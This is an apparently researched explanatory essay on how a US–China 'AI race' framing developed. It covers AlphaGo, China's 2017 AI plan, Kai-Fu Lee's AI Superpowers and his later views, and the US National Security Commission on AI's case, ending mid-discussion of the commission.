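# How writers framed a US–China AI race before 2024, and what later AGI scenarios took from them

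## The events of 2016 to 2018 behind talk of an AI race

The race frame is the description of artificial intelligence (AI) development as a contest between the United States and China that one of them will win. American officials, executives and journalists took it up between 2016 and 2018, after a program beat the world's best players of the board game Go and Beijing published an AI plan with dates in it. The main works that gave the frame its shape, or disputed it, run from 2013 to 2023:

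- **2013:** Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of AI teams that skimp on safety in order to finish first.
- **2014:** Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, on machines far more capable than the best humans, and on what a project with a large lead could do with them.
- **2015:** P. W. Singer and August Cole, *Ghost Fleet*, a novel in which China and Russia go to war with the United States.
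- **2018:** Kai-Fu Lee, *AI Superpowers*, a Beijing venture capitalist's account of the business competition.
- **2021:** the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by the US Congress, *Final Report*; Elliot Ackerman and James Stavridis, *2034*, another novel of a US–China war; and Paul Scharre, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*.
- **2023:** Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, with racing as one of its four sources of danger.

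### What AI meant in those years

Most people who wrote about AI and China around 2018 had deep learning in mind. A deep-learning program is a layered network of simple computing units that adjusts itself until it fits a very large set of examples, so nobody has to write its rules by hand. *AI Nationalism*, published by the investor Ian Hogarth in June 2018, cited programs that classified skin cancers with human-level accuracy and a Microsoft system that translated Chinese news stories into English as well as non-expert translators did.

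The method needed many examples. In *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, explained that AI could learn to predict traffic far more easily than terrorism, because traffic happens every day and terrorism is rare. This need for examples is why people in those years paid attention to who held the most data.

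Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Hogarth saw "a huge gulf" between AGI and the best game-playing programs of the day, though he thought competition between states might bring AGI sooner. Most writers on the US–China contest left it out, except for the researchers who worried about safety.

Writers at the time also mixed several ideas of what kind of contest this was. In a technology race, competitors gain much from being ahead of the others, not only from having the technology. An arms race is a competition between states to build up military power against each other. Hogarth wrote of an "arms race" but said he mostly meant it figuratively, for a competition in which an actor's gains depend partly on its strength relative to a rival. He saw a smaller, literal arms race within it, over autonomous weapons and cyberattack.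 A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads through the whole economy and has no single use. Ryan Hass and Zach Balin of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compared AI with electricity and the steam engine. It is hard to say what it would have meant for one country to win a race for electricity, and much of the later disagreement about AI comes from that difficulty.

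### The Pentagon's Third Offset

The military background predates the Go matches. An offset strategy is an attempt to cancel an opponent's strength with better technology and new ways of organising forces, instead of matching its numbers. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), Work identified two earlier US examples. In the 1950s the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to make up for the larger Soviet armies in Europe. That threat stopped being credible once the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity, and from 1973 the Pentagon worked towards conventional weapons that almost never missed. By 2015 Russia and China were spending heavily to get such weapons too.

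The answer to this was the Third Offset, which Chuck Hagel, then defense secretary, had first set out in 2014, according to Cohen (2017), in *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia*. Work's short version, which Defense One quoted in *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), was that AI and autonomy would lead to "a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". The longer version had five parts:

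- learning systems for jobs too fast for people, such as cyber defence
- software that helps commanders decide
- wearable aids for soldiers
- crewed and uncrewed vehicles that fight together
- semi-autonomous weapons that keep working under electronic attack.

Work held that only humans should decide to use lethal force, but wanted machines to handle defence when an attack came at machine speed.

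In his 2015 speech, Work expected strikingly little from being first, given what came later. In the 1970s the Pentagon could assume that the Soviets would be unable to follow it into advanced electronics. But commercial firms were driving AI, he said, so everybody would have it, and "we shouldn't count on a lasting advantage". He compared the situation to the years between the world wars, when every power could buy radios, aircraft and tanks, and the advantage went to whoever combined them best. He expected many fast followers, competitors that catch up by copying, adapting or stealing the leader's technology, and could accept that so long as the United States remained "a fast leader". He was describing a competition with no end point, and he expected to spend only about $12 billion to $15 billion on war games, experiments and demonstrations in the 2017 budget. But he already presented the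 competition as forced on the United States by others, citing China's heavy investment in robotics and talk of fully robotic units by Russia's chief of the general staff.

### AlphaGo

Go has more possible board positions than the known universe has atoms, so a computer cannot win by brute-force search, which is roughly how IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaGo, a deep-learning program from DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, trained on 30 million moves by human experts. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017, in Wuzhen, China, it beat Ke Jie, a 19-year-old Chinese player then ranked first in the world, by three games to none.

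Lee says more than 280 million people in China watched the 2016 match. Hogarth says 60 million people watched live. The two figures may measure different things, but either is a very large audience for a board game. Chinese military researchers held workshops on what the match implied for command decisions. When Ke Jie later played his own match, the authorities blocked live coverage, as Axios reported in *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017).

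Two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told the *New York Times* that the Go matches played a part in moving it to act, and Quartz repeated their account. That evidence is thin. The State Council, China's cabinet, completed its AI plan on 8 July 2017, six weeks after Ke Jie's last game. The plan was long and many ministries had to agree on it, so it probably took more than six weeks to write. The government had also issued a three-year AI programme before that plan. If Go mattered, the 2016 match is the more likely cause. Hogarth mentions another possible influence, the Obama White House's 2016 report on the future of AI, which was widely read in China, where officials thought they were behind the United States in AI policy.

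### The Chinese plan of July 2017

China's State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan has three steps, each with a target date. Four China specialists soon translated it in full into English, published as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| By | Level China should reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
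| 2020 | Overall technology and applications "in step with globally advanced levels" | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications world-leading; China "the world's primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

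The plan uses the language of competition from its first paragraph. Its drafters wanted to build China's "first-mover advantage", meaning the benefit of reaching a capability before rivals, whether or not that benefit lasts. They called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wrote of occupying its "commanding heights". Like Work, they described other countries as having already started. They wrote that "the world's major developed countries" were making AI a strategy for competitiveness and national security, and that China had to respond. They never named the United States, and none of the plan's dated targets refers to AGI.

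China's 2017 "New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan" acknowledges that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. Much of it is about hospitals, courts, farms, traffic and care for the old, and it leaves the choice of technical direction largely to companies. One short section covers military-civilian integration, in which civilian laboratories and the armed forces would share AI research and use it to support command decisions and defence equipment.

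The plan's translators disagreed about how far it was an attempt to beat other countries. In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Rogier Creemers argued that the plan was "not a moonshot" because it lacked a single clear goal. He saw it as a long wish list, with some items included to satisfy rival parts of the bureaucracy. He thought the leadership was mainly concerned with a domestic problem, the gap between what Chinese people needed and what the economy could produce. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster doubted that one nation could lead in AI generally, since a program that excels at Chinese may be useless in another language. Elsa Kania took the plan's ambition more literally. She stressed its detail, funding and military side, and thought China might surpass the United States.

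American summaries soon went further than the Chinese plan itself. Schmidt, who said he had read it, said in November 2017 that China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. The plan's 2025 target covers only "some technologies and applications", and "us" is Schmidt's addition. Hass and Balin, who thought the arms-race comparison concealed more than it clarified, gave the 2030 goal as becoming "a global leader". Readers who relied on English paraphrases could therefore conclude either that China planned to dominate AI or that it planned to become one of the leading countries. The original goal is between the two. The plan aims for first place as a centre of innovation but does not describe what China would do to others from that position.

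### Putin's remark, and how the field narrowed to two

On 1 September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, opened the school year with a televised lesson. The Kremlin expected more than a million pupils to watch online, and the programme covered nuclear icebreakers and telemedicine as well as AI (*National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future*, 2017). Putin said that AI held colossal opportunities and threats that were hard to predict, and that whoever led in it "will become the ruler of the world", as Meyer (2017) reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. According to GantNews, he added that nobody should have a monopoly, and that if Russia led it would share the technology as it shared nuclear technology.

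Most retellings left out the second half of Putin's remark. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) opens with the remark, ends the quotation at "the ruler of the world", and credits Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. Elon Musk replied on Twitter, in a post reproduced by The Moscow Times, that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. A talk to schoolchildren is weak evidence about Russian policy, but it gave people who already believed in a race a sentence to quote.

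The sentence also came from Russia, and Musk wrote in reply of "China, Russia, soon all countries with strong computer science". Other governments were funding AI too. Hogarth lists $863 million over five years from South Korea, partly in response to AlphaGo, then €1.5 billion over four years from France and £600 million from Britain. He also gives the best reason why accounts of the race narrowed to two countries, which is that seven companies, all headquartered in the United States or China, dominated the commercial use of AI.

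### Whose Sputnik moment?

A "Sputnik moment" is a rival's feat that shocks a country into a national effort. The term refers to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Americans could see it cross the night sky, and their alarm led to the creation of NASA, large subsidies for science teaching and, twelve years later, the Moon landing.

In the commentary of 2017, China was the first country said to have had a Sputnik moment in AI. An article carried in August by the think tank CNAS (2017) argued that AlphaGo had been a wake-up call like Sputnik, this time for China rather than the United States. Lee opened his argument for China's strengths with the same comparison the next year. Within months of the CNAS article, Americans were applying the comparison to their own country. Schmidt recalled Sputnik, NASA and the interstate highways in his November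 speech at CNAS and told his audience, "This is that moment". Work, by then out of office, agreed that the country needed a national strategy, but when reporters asked whether it would make such an effort without a shock, he answered, in Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* (2017), "If we wait for the Sputnik moment, we will be too far behind." A year later, in *China's application of AI should be a Sputnik moment for the U.S.*, Ignatius (2018) found corporate and government leaders still saying that China's use of AI ought to be such a moment.

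The comparison described a shock that China had already experienced, caused by a machine that belonged to an American company. In the United States, it was used to call for a shock, with a planning document as the main evidence. Breaking Defense made the warning stronger than it was in the transcript, where Schmidt expected the American lead to last about five years, after which the two countries would be "at the same level, possibly". Breaking Defense reported that he expected China to catch up by then and pass the United States "extremely quickly". Schmidt and Work went on to chair and vice-chair the commission that reported in 2021.

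The publication record does not fit well with the comparison's other implication, that China had been inactive in AI until 2016. In *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019) counted English-language AI papers up to 2018. They found that China had drawn level with the United States between 2008 and 2009, after which its growth slowed to roughly the American rate. They saw no sign in the data of a competition starting between the two research communities, which seemed closely linked. This suggests that the rapid change in 2017 was in how people talked about AI rather than in the research itself. However, the count ignores quality and leaves out papers in Chinese, and the 2017 plan had barely a year to affect it, so it offers little evidence about the plan's results.

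### Japan, 1982

Washington had reacted similarly to a foreign government's AI programme a generation earlier. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "Fifth Generation" computers, which would reason over stored knowledge using many processors at once. In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, a warning that Japan could take the lead in computing from the United States. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also started the Strategic Computing Initiative that year and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. The main planned demonstrations were a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The Japanese project produced working parallel machines but had almost no commercial success, partly because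 ordinary computers had improved so quickly during the project. DARPA did not achieve machine intelligence either, and by the early 1990s it had shifted its effort to high-performance computing.

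## Kai-Fu Lee's case that data and implementation favour China

Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018, is mostly about companies, whereas Feigenbaum and McCorduck had warned Americans about a foreign government's research project. Lee was born in Taiwan, earned a doctorate in speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University, and started Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. He later ran Google's Chinese business, and left in 2009 to found the venture capital firm that became Sinovation Ventures. The book reached number six on a *New York Times* best-seller list, and US senators read advance copies, according to a profile that The Wire China published in January 2025.

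Lee thought American researchers were well ahead of Chinese ones. He also thought their lead would soon matter little commercially, because making money from AI now depended on work that Chinese companies did better.

### From discovery to implementation

Lee made this case at *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, a public Council on Foreign Relations meeting in New York in October 2018. He began by saying that AI had produced only one real breakthrough in 62 years, deep learning, and that it was about ten years old. Engineers were applying the same algorithm in more and more places, he said, though news about machines that play Go or diagnose cancer gave the impression of one breakthrough after another. He compared deep learning to electricity, a single breakthrough that made many inventions possible.

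Lee argued in his book that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. In an age of discovery, whoever has the new idea has a huge edge. Lee said in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, that once many practitioners know the algorithms, what matters is speed, execution, capital and access to data. He thought China had the edge in all four.

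Lee estimated that the world had perhaps a thousand top AI researchers, among whom Americans outnumbered Chinese ten to one. China had more of the perhaps hundred thousand ordinary experts than the United States, and many more of the million engineers with some AI training. He gave these round numbers in a conversation, without a source. He concluded that China was "fully equipped with engineers to build AI products, but not to disrupt AI". He did not expect China to catch up in top researchers soon, because American universities recruit from the whole world while Chinese universities mostly attract Chinese students.

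The last factor is data. Lee said that a company that wants better AI should get more data before it hires three brilliant scientists. He argued that if a Chinese and an American company have equal skill and funding, the one with more data will build the better product, and he expected that to be the Chinese company.

Almost all of Lee's argument depends on its first step, the premise that no "deep learning 2.0" was coming. He told his audience that this premise "may very well be wrong", and that if such a breakthrough came, the United States would probably lead again. He thought one was possible within ten years but would not guess how likely it was, and he advised Americans to spend more on fundamental research to be ready for it. Many of the people who repeated his forecast left out this condition.

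### Data, entrepreneurs, engineers and the state

Lee writes that creating an AI superpower takes "abundant data, tenacious entrepreneurs, well-trained AI scientists, and a supportive policy environment" (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to the book).

Lee estimated that China had three to four times as many users as the United States, and that each produced three to four times as much data because Chinese people used their phones to pay for things, order food, travel and even pay taxes. He multiplied the two estimates and rounded the result to a tenfold advantage in data. His slides for *The Era of AI* (2020) give larger ratios for single activities: ten times as many food deliveries, fifty times as much spending by phone, and 300 times as many rides on shared bicycles. Chinese mobile payments in 2017 came to $18.8 trillion, which exceeded the country's GDP because the same money changes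 hands many times a year.

Entrepreneurs matter in Lee's argument because start-ups don't begin with clean data. They have to find a business that produces enough of it, then do what Lee called "very hard, dirty, ugly work" to make the AI profitable. He thought Chinese founders had learned to do this in a market with few rules, where they copied foreign products and one another's, worked from nine in the morning to nine at night six days a week, and wanted their competitors to fail. His favourite example was WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. Tencent kept adding features and dropping the ones users ignored, rather than relying on a single breakthrough like the iPhone, until WeChat combined the functions of Facebook, PayPal, Uber and a dozen other apps.

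Lee gave the Chinese state a smaller role than most American commentators did. He thought Beijing set a tone and left the spending to others. As far as he knew, the State Council had attached no money to its 2017 AI plan, but the companies he had funded sold more software after it because banks that read the plan became more willing to buy. Local governments did the building, and Lee described a new city the size of Chicago, with pedestrians on an upper level and cars below, and a highway in Zhejiang province with sensors that communicate with vehicles. In the United States, the truckers' union was asking President Trump to forbid tests of driverless trucks on highways. On his slides, Lee summarised the plan's goal for 2020 as to "lead AI technology & applications", which overstated the plan's ambition, as Schmidt's summary did.

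### How more users make better AI

Lee emphasised data because of a feedback loop, which he drew as a circle on his slides. More data makes a better product, which attracts more users. Those users produce more data and bring in revenue, which pays for more scientists and machines.

A lending app made by one of his companies shows how this works. A borrower lets the app read data from their phone, and it decides within about two seconds whether to lend. It can use facts no loan officer would consider, such as the phone's battery level, which correlated slightly with repayment. Suppose the company has made a million loans and 3 per cent have gone bad. As it makes three million more, the app learns from each result and the default rate falls. The company can then offer better terms, so more people borrow from it.

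If the loop works like this, a large home market becomes an advantage in technology. One slide reads "Big Market = Big Data = Best AI". The loop also favours companies that are already large, and Lee agreed with a questioner who suggested that AI would strengthen monopolies. He thought the main check on them in China was that companies habitually moved into each other's markets. WeChat, for example, took about 40 per cent of mobile payments from Alipay, which had seemed unassailable.

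Lee did not estimate how quickly the benefit of extra data shrinks. In his example, each new loan lowers the default rate by "a tiny little bit". Ten times the data might mean a far better product or one that customers can barely tell apart from its rival, and the strength of China's advantage depends on which.

### The four waves

Lee divided the uses of AI into four waves, which started at different times and move at different speeds but overlap (*Fortune*, October 2018).

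**Internet AI** learns about users from what they do online, such as clicking or buying, so nobody has to label the data by hand. One example is Facebook's news feed, which selects stories to keep people on the site.

**Business AI** uses records that companies already hold. A bank can train a program on its past transactions to detect credit-card fraud or decide on loans.

**Perception AI** recognises sights and sounds. In a shop like Amazon Go, the system uses cameras to identify what a customer puts in a pocket, then charges for it without a cashier.

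**Autonomous AI** can also move and handle things. Lee's examples included fruit-picking machines, driverless cars and a $300,000 automatic dishwasher. He thought the dishwasher would pay for itself in a year and a half at a restaurant that employed five people to wash up.

In the book, Lee estimated the balance of capabilities between the two countries in each wave. Each pair of numbers lists China's share first, then that of the United States.

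| Wave | Began | 2018 | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | 1998 | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Business AI | 2004 | 10–90 | 30–70 |
| Perception AI | 2011 | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| Autonomous AI | 2015 | 10–90 | 50–50 |

Lee, an investor, based the scores on his own judgement rather than a formula. They favour China less than the book's reputation suggests. He expected China to lead in two waves, draw level in one and remain well behind in the other. A plain average of the four scores gives China 32.5 per cent in 2018 and 55 per cent in 2023, though nothing suggests the waves are equally important.

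Lee thought the United States led in business AI because Chinese hospitals, banks and insurers had not yet put most of their records into usable digital form. He told McKinsey that this lead would probably last five years or longer. In perception AI, he pointed out that the most valuable companies in speech recognition, face recognition and drones were already Chinese. He expected China's new roads and cities to let its driverless-car companies test more and so collect more data.

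### Lee on AGI, arms races and jobs

Lee's case did not depend on AGI, which he did not expect soon. He called current AI a "super pattern recognizer" that handled one narrow field at a time, and was "pretty confident" that nobody would see human-level intelligence within twenty years. He thought that most people who predicted an AI takeover were not AI experts, and that some of them wanted to sell books.

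Lee also rejected the comparison with weapons. One of his last slides reads, "But AI is not nuclear weapon, it is electricity". This was partly because he thought the Chinese and American internet had become "parallel universes", with different apps, investors and customers. When a Chinese fund backs a Chinese company that sells to Chinese customers, he reasoned, no American company loses. Lee thought both countries could do very well at once. He expected them to "co-lead" and leave other countries far behind, with much of the new wealth going to a few companies in each.

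The second half of the book concerns what Lee called the "real AI crisis", unemployment and inequality in both countries. He thought roughly half of the world's jobs were in danger, though he left open whether it would take 15, 20 or 30 years. Earlier technologies had created new jobs to replace the old ones, but electricity took more than a century to spread, which gave people time to adjust, while AI might give them one generation. Lee doubted that government payments would be enough, because people also get a sense of worth from work. He proposed a stipend for care, community service and education, where people want a human being to do the work. The idea came partly from his diagnosis of advanced lymphoma in 2013, after which he decided that his hundred-hour work weeks had been a mistake.

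### What the newspapers did with it

The press was mainly interested in the first half. The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018) reported that China needed "five years" to take the lead. *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*, a news item on the website of New York University's Tandon engineering school, gave the figure as two years and applied the forecast to "business AI". Lee's book uses that term for the one wave of AI in which he expected the United States to stay clearly ahead.

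Chinese coverage could be just as warlike. *A tale of two tech giants* (Xing, 2018), a *China Daily* article, put the heading "War of two kingdoms" over an account of a "battle for AI supremacy". But Xing also reported that Lee had told an audience in Shanghai that the United States led in basic research by at least ten years. Lee thought this lead gave it little advantage because academics publish their results for anyone to use. Xing gave the forecast as only a slight Chinese lead in five years, which fits the scores.

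The idea of an arms race was already spreading when Lee's book appeared. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, counted fewer than 300 Google results for "AI arms race" before 2016 and more than 50,000 when they wrote. Lee had worked on both sides and his book included a five-year forecast, so reporters could quote him as an authority. The book's effect on policy is harder to judge, since senators may read a book early without acting on it.

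Lee is partly responsible for the race framing. He titled his book *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order* and wrote that China was to data what Saudi Arabia is to oil. *Fortune* (2018) reported in November that he had told a conference that companies were "in a global race to see who can implement faster and better". IEEE Spectrum called the book "something of a bait and switch" because it starts by describing a contest for global dominance and then tells readers not to worry about who wins.

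### Objections and his answers

**Is data like oil?** Oil from one well can replace oil from another, but a record of bicycle rides is no use for diagnosing cancer. Lee's own account of deep learning, which in his words works in "one single domain", makes this a serious difficulty for a national total. In MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), Matt Sheehan separated five properties of data and found that neither country led on all of them:

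- **Quantity:** mixed. WeChat could grow fast at home but had only 1.1 billion users, against 2.3 billion for Facebook, most of them outside the United States.
- **Depth:** China ahead, because phones there recorded so much of people's lives offline.
- **Quality:** the United States ahead, with more accurate records and more of them in digital form.
- **Diversity:** the United States ahead, because its companies had users of many languages and ethnicities, although Chinese data covered both rich city dwellers and poor farmers.
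- **Access to public spaces:** China ahead, because cities shared camera data with companies. Many of the cameras had no AI in them, however.

IEEE Spectrum asked Lee whether Tencent really had more data than Google. He conceded that Google probably had more users, but said that its data from Estonia might not help it in India, and that it could be better to know a great deal about people who share a language, a culture and a way of paying.

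Lee counted uniform data as a strength while Sheehan counted it as a weakness, and each can be right about different products. Detailed data about Shanghai improves a program that recommends dinner there, but a face-recognition system trained on a billion Chinese faces may fail in Norway or Ethiopia. Lee's argument therefore applies best to services that Chinese companies sell at home, and less to world leadership. Sheehan also raised a possibility that would weaken Lee's argument more. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, generated its own training data by simulation. If that method spread, user data would matter less, and advanced chips and research talent would matter more.

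Lee had a financial interest in the case he was making. His slides list five AI "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion) with a combined value of $23 billion, in which his firm, Sinovation, held stakes. One was in face recognition, a field he cited as proof of Chinese strength. The Wire China later found Chinese government bodies among the investors in his funds, including a finance bureau in the city of Xiamen that had put in about $68 million. Lee repeatedly mentioned his investments in his talks. Disclosing them didn't remove the conflict of interest, but it lets readers discount his choice of examples. Most steps in his argument, such as the number of users, can be checked without relying on him.

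Lee may have made the Chinese state look too harmless. Elizabeth Economy of the Council on Foreign Relations asked him about AI as a tool of repression and whether he discussed limits with officials. He answered that no government consulted him on anything and that he was happy to be left alone, but he did not address repression. When a reporter asked about Made in China 2025, Beijing's main industrial programme, he said he had not studied or read it.

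The gap affects Lee's forecast as well as the ethics. Sheehan described how face-recognition companies worked with the police, collected hundreds of millions of face scans and helped the state track the Uighur minority. The government therefore supplied data and bought the product in perception AI, the wave in which Lee gave China its largest lead. "Setting the tone" is a poor description of that role.

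According to ITIF's (2018) summary of his review, Rob Atkinson, the president of a technology policy institute in Washington, praised the first half of Lee's book but thought the second half, on jobs, showed why computer scientists should leave economics to economists. He noted that Chinese elites were cheering AI on, while books like Lee's were spreading what he called the Luddite argument in the West. Lee's argument about speed partly answers Atkinson, but it assumes that companies would adopt AI far faster than they had adopted electricity, which was the point in dispute.

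### What Lee has said since ChatGPT

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Lee founded 01.AI in Beijing in March 2023 to build similar models. He said he had seen the world dividing into parallel universes and feared that Chinese businesses would be left without the technology. Investors valued 01.AI at over a billion dollars within eight months. *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* (Rai, 2024) reports Lee saying in May 2024 that China had still not had its equivalent. His 2018 case for China had allowed for an exception, a new advance led by Americans, and that had more or less happened.

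That February, Lee told The Economic Club of New York (2024) that "data is the new oil" still held for the new systems. But these models need different data, because they learn by predicting the next word in what he called "all the text in the whole world". Records of Chinese payments and bicycle rides are a small part of what such a model needs, so the tenfold advantage of 2018 does not obviously carry over.

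Lee's view of the technology had changed more. In 2018 he had described AI as a narrow pattern recogniser, but in this talk he said it outperformed any single human "by a mile". He also called the existential threats from AI a legitimate problem before moving on to business. Ma (2024), in *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*, reported that Lee considered his employment forecast for 2027 "uncannily accurate", although he had treated the date as debatable in the IEEE Spectrum interview.

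By October 2025 Lee was describing several contests rather than one. In a video talk to a San Francisco conference, reported by VentureBeat, he said the United States led in research. He said it also led in selling AI to businesses, because Chinese companies still disliked paying for software by subscription. He expected China to lead in consumer apps and in robots, where it had cheaper manufacturing and more willing investors. He said China also led in open models, which developers publish for others to download and adapt, and that the ten highest-rated were all Chinese. But he expected most of the money to stay with closed models, which developers do not publish. He now also worried that racing could push people to release products with flaws that others could exploit, and said "I think some terrible event will happen".

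A month later, Lee described the difference as one of ambition in a Bloomberg interview, which the blogger mvark (2025) transcribed in *Kai-Fu Lee on China-US AI Race*. He said American companies were betting that one of them would reach AGI first and crush the rest. Chinese companies competed too, but they learned from each other's published models, and he compared them to a study group of smart children who might not be geniuses. This resembles his 2018 argument that many competent people can make up for a shortage of brilliant ones, with open models in place of user data.

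Lee's own company, 01.AI, also moved from building models to applying them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* that Lee conceded the competition to build models after DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released a highly capable open model in early 2025. The company now adapts other companies' open models for business customers, and half of its business comes from outside China. Lee therefore has a commercial interest in persuading buyers that such models are good enough.

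Chips hardly figured in Lee's 2018 argument but come up in almost all his recent interviews. By then Washington had imposed export controls, which limit sales of chips, chipmaking tools and other technology abroad. Lee called managing without the best chips "not fun". In September 2026 he estimated that DeepSeek had perhaps 1 to 3 per cent of the computing power of its American competitors and got nearly comparable results, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *李开复：中国AI将赢得全球覆盖战，靠开源和极致效率* (2026). He compared OpenAI and the American company Anthropic with Apple, and the Chinese companies with Google when it offered Android phone software to makers of cheaper phones. He expected people in developing countries who could not afford the best model to take one that matched the best of six months earlier at a third of the price. He therefore predicted that China would win on coverage, meaning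 the number of people and places its models reach.

Two months later, in an interview reported in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (2026), Lee put the best Chinese models six to twelve months behind the leading American ones. He said it was reasonable to doubt that China could make a breakthrough, because the United States was "way ahead on that". He denied that export controls were the main reason Chinese companies used less computing power, and thought they would have been frugal anyway. He also denied that the government had organised the turn to open models, which he attributed to competition. Above all, he thought that Chinese companies wanted profit, and that Americans were wrong to assume they wanted to reach AGI first. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reported that more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025 included investors with ties to the government. Those ties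 make it harder to treat the companies as purely commercial, but they are not evidence that the investors are paying for AGI.

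## The US security commission's case that America must win

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) started from many of the same facts as Lee, including China's huge number of internet users, but concluded that the United States had to win.

Congress set up the commission in 2018 through the annual defence act. It wanted advice on how AI could serve the country's security and defence, according to NSCAI's *Preface*. Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 members, who were technologists, business executives, academics and security officials. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and Robert Work was vice chair. The commissioners began work in spring 2019, and Congress wrote some of their early proposals into law before they submitted the final report on 1 March 2021. They approved it unanimously, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on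 AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

### Why the commissioners thought America had to win

NSCAI's *Final Report* begins by arguing that a machine that perceives, evaluates and acts faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field, civilian or military. The commissioners' clearest example was defence. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) said that AI would cut decision times from minutes to seconds, and that the best human operator could not stop many machines making thousands of manoeuvres a second. A country without AI would therefore be open to attack even if it had no wish to attack anyone. This argument doesn't depend on a race with China. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, also expected criminals and terrorists to put AI software on ordinary commercial drones.

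The commissioners also argued that the United States' technological lead, which they called the backbone of its economic and military power, was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. That history is doubtful, because Americans had been just as alarmed by Soviet satellites in 1957 and by Japanese computers in the 1980s. But the Soviet Union never had a strong consumer technology industry, and Japan was an ally, so the commissioners had some reason to think China was a new kind of rival.

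The commission thought China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within ten years "if current trends do not change". In NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, it acknowledged that the leading indexes still put the United States ahead, but said the gap was closing quickly and China had "a reasonable chance" of passing the United States. This was a more cautious estimate than Schmidt's in 2017, when he gave the American lead about five years. At the meeting that approved the report, he said that "we are ahead but that they are catching up", as quoted in Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds*.

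The commissioners were less cautious about China's intentions. They cited DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan, and wrote in the draft that China was carrying out a centrally directed scheme to extract AI knowledge from abroad through espionage, recruitment and investment. Creemers, one of the translators, had read the same plan as a wish list, and Lee believed the State Council had attached no money to it. The commissioners' better evidence was Beijing's support for "national champion" companies and the laws that make it almost impossible for a company in China to keep its data from the authorities. Even if the plan was only a wish list, these laws are hard to reconcile with Lee's picture of a government that only sets the tone.

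The commissioners cared who led in AI for political reasons. They wrote that Chinese companies and researchers had contributed a great deal to the field, and that none of this would have worried them if China were not a one-party state that threatened American interests. Schmidt and Work called the contest "a values competition" and cited China's use of AI for surveillance and repression as a warning. In the draft, the commissioners also noted that more than half of the world's advanced democracies used AI surveillance, and asked the United States to put legal limits on its own use.

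The commissioners next argued that early advances lead to more advances. The draft bases this on the feedback loop between users and data that Lee drew on his slides. Lee thought the loop would make a few companies very rich, and the commissioners expected it to leave a few platforms dominant worldwide. They feared that if these platforms were Chinese, Beijing could collect data on foreign users and pressure their governments. Lee had treated the Chinese and American internets as parallel universes, but the commissioners had in mind competition between the two countries' companies for users elsewhere, such as in Brazil or Indonesia.

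In the draft, the commissioners had said only that whoever turned AI into applications first would have the advantage. In the same place in the final report, they made the broader claim that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". Neither version fits easily with their statements that many AI tools were public, that the hardware for many military uses was available off the shelf, and that in time states would differ less in the quality of their AI than in how they used it. If so, being first might not be worth much for long.

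The two ideas can be reconciled. Schmidt and Work worried that the cost of computing power and data was rising so fast at the cutting edge that only a few companies and powerful states could make the biggest breakthroughs, even while older tools spread to everybody. The leader's advantage would then last as long as it takes a breakthrough to become an ordinary tool. That could be ten years or six months, and the case for urgency depends heavily on which. Work had said in 2015 that the Pentagon should not count on a lasting advantage from AI.

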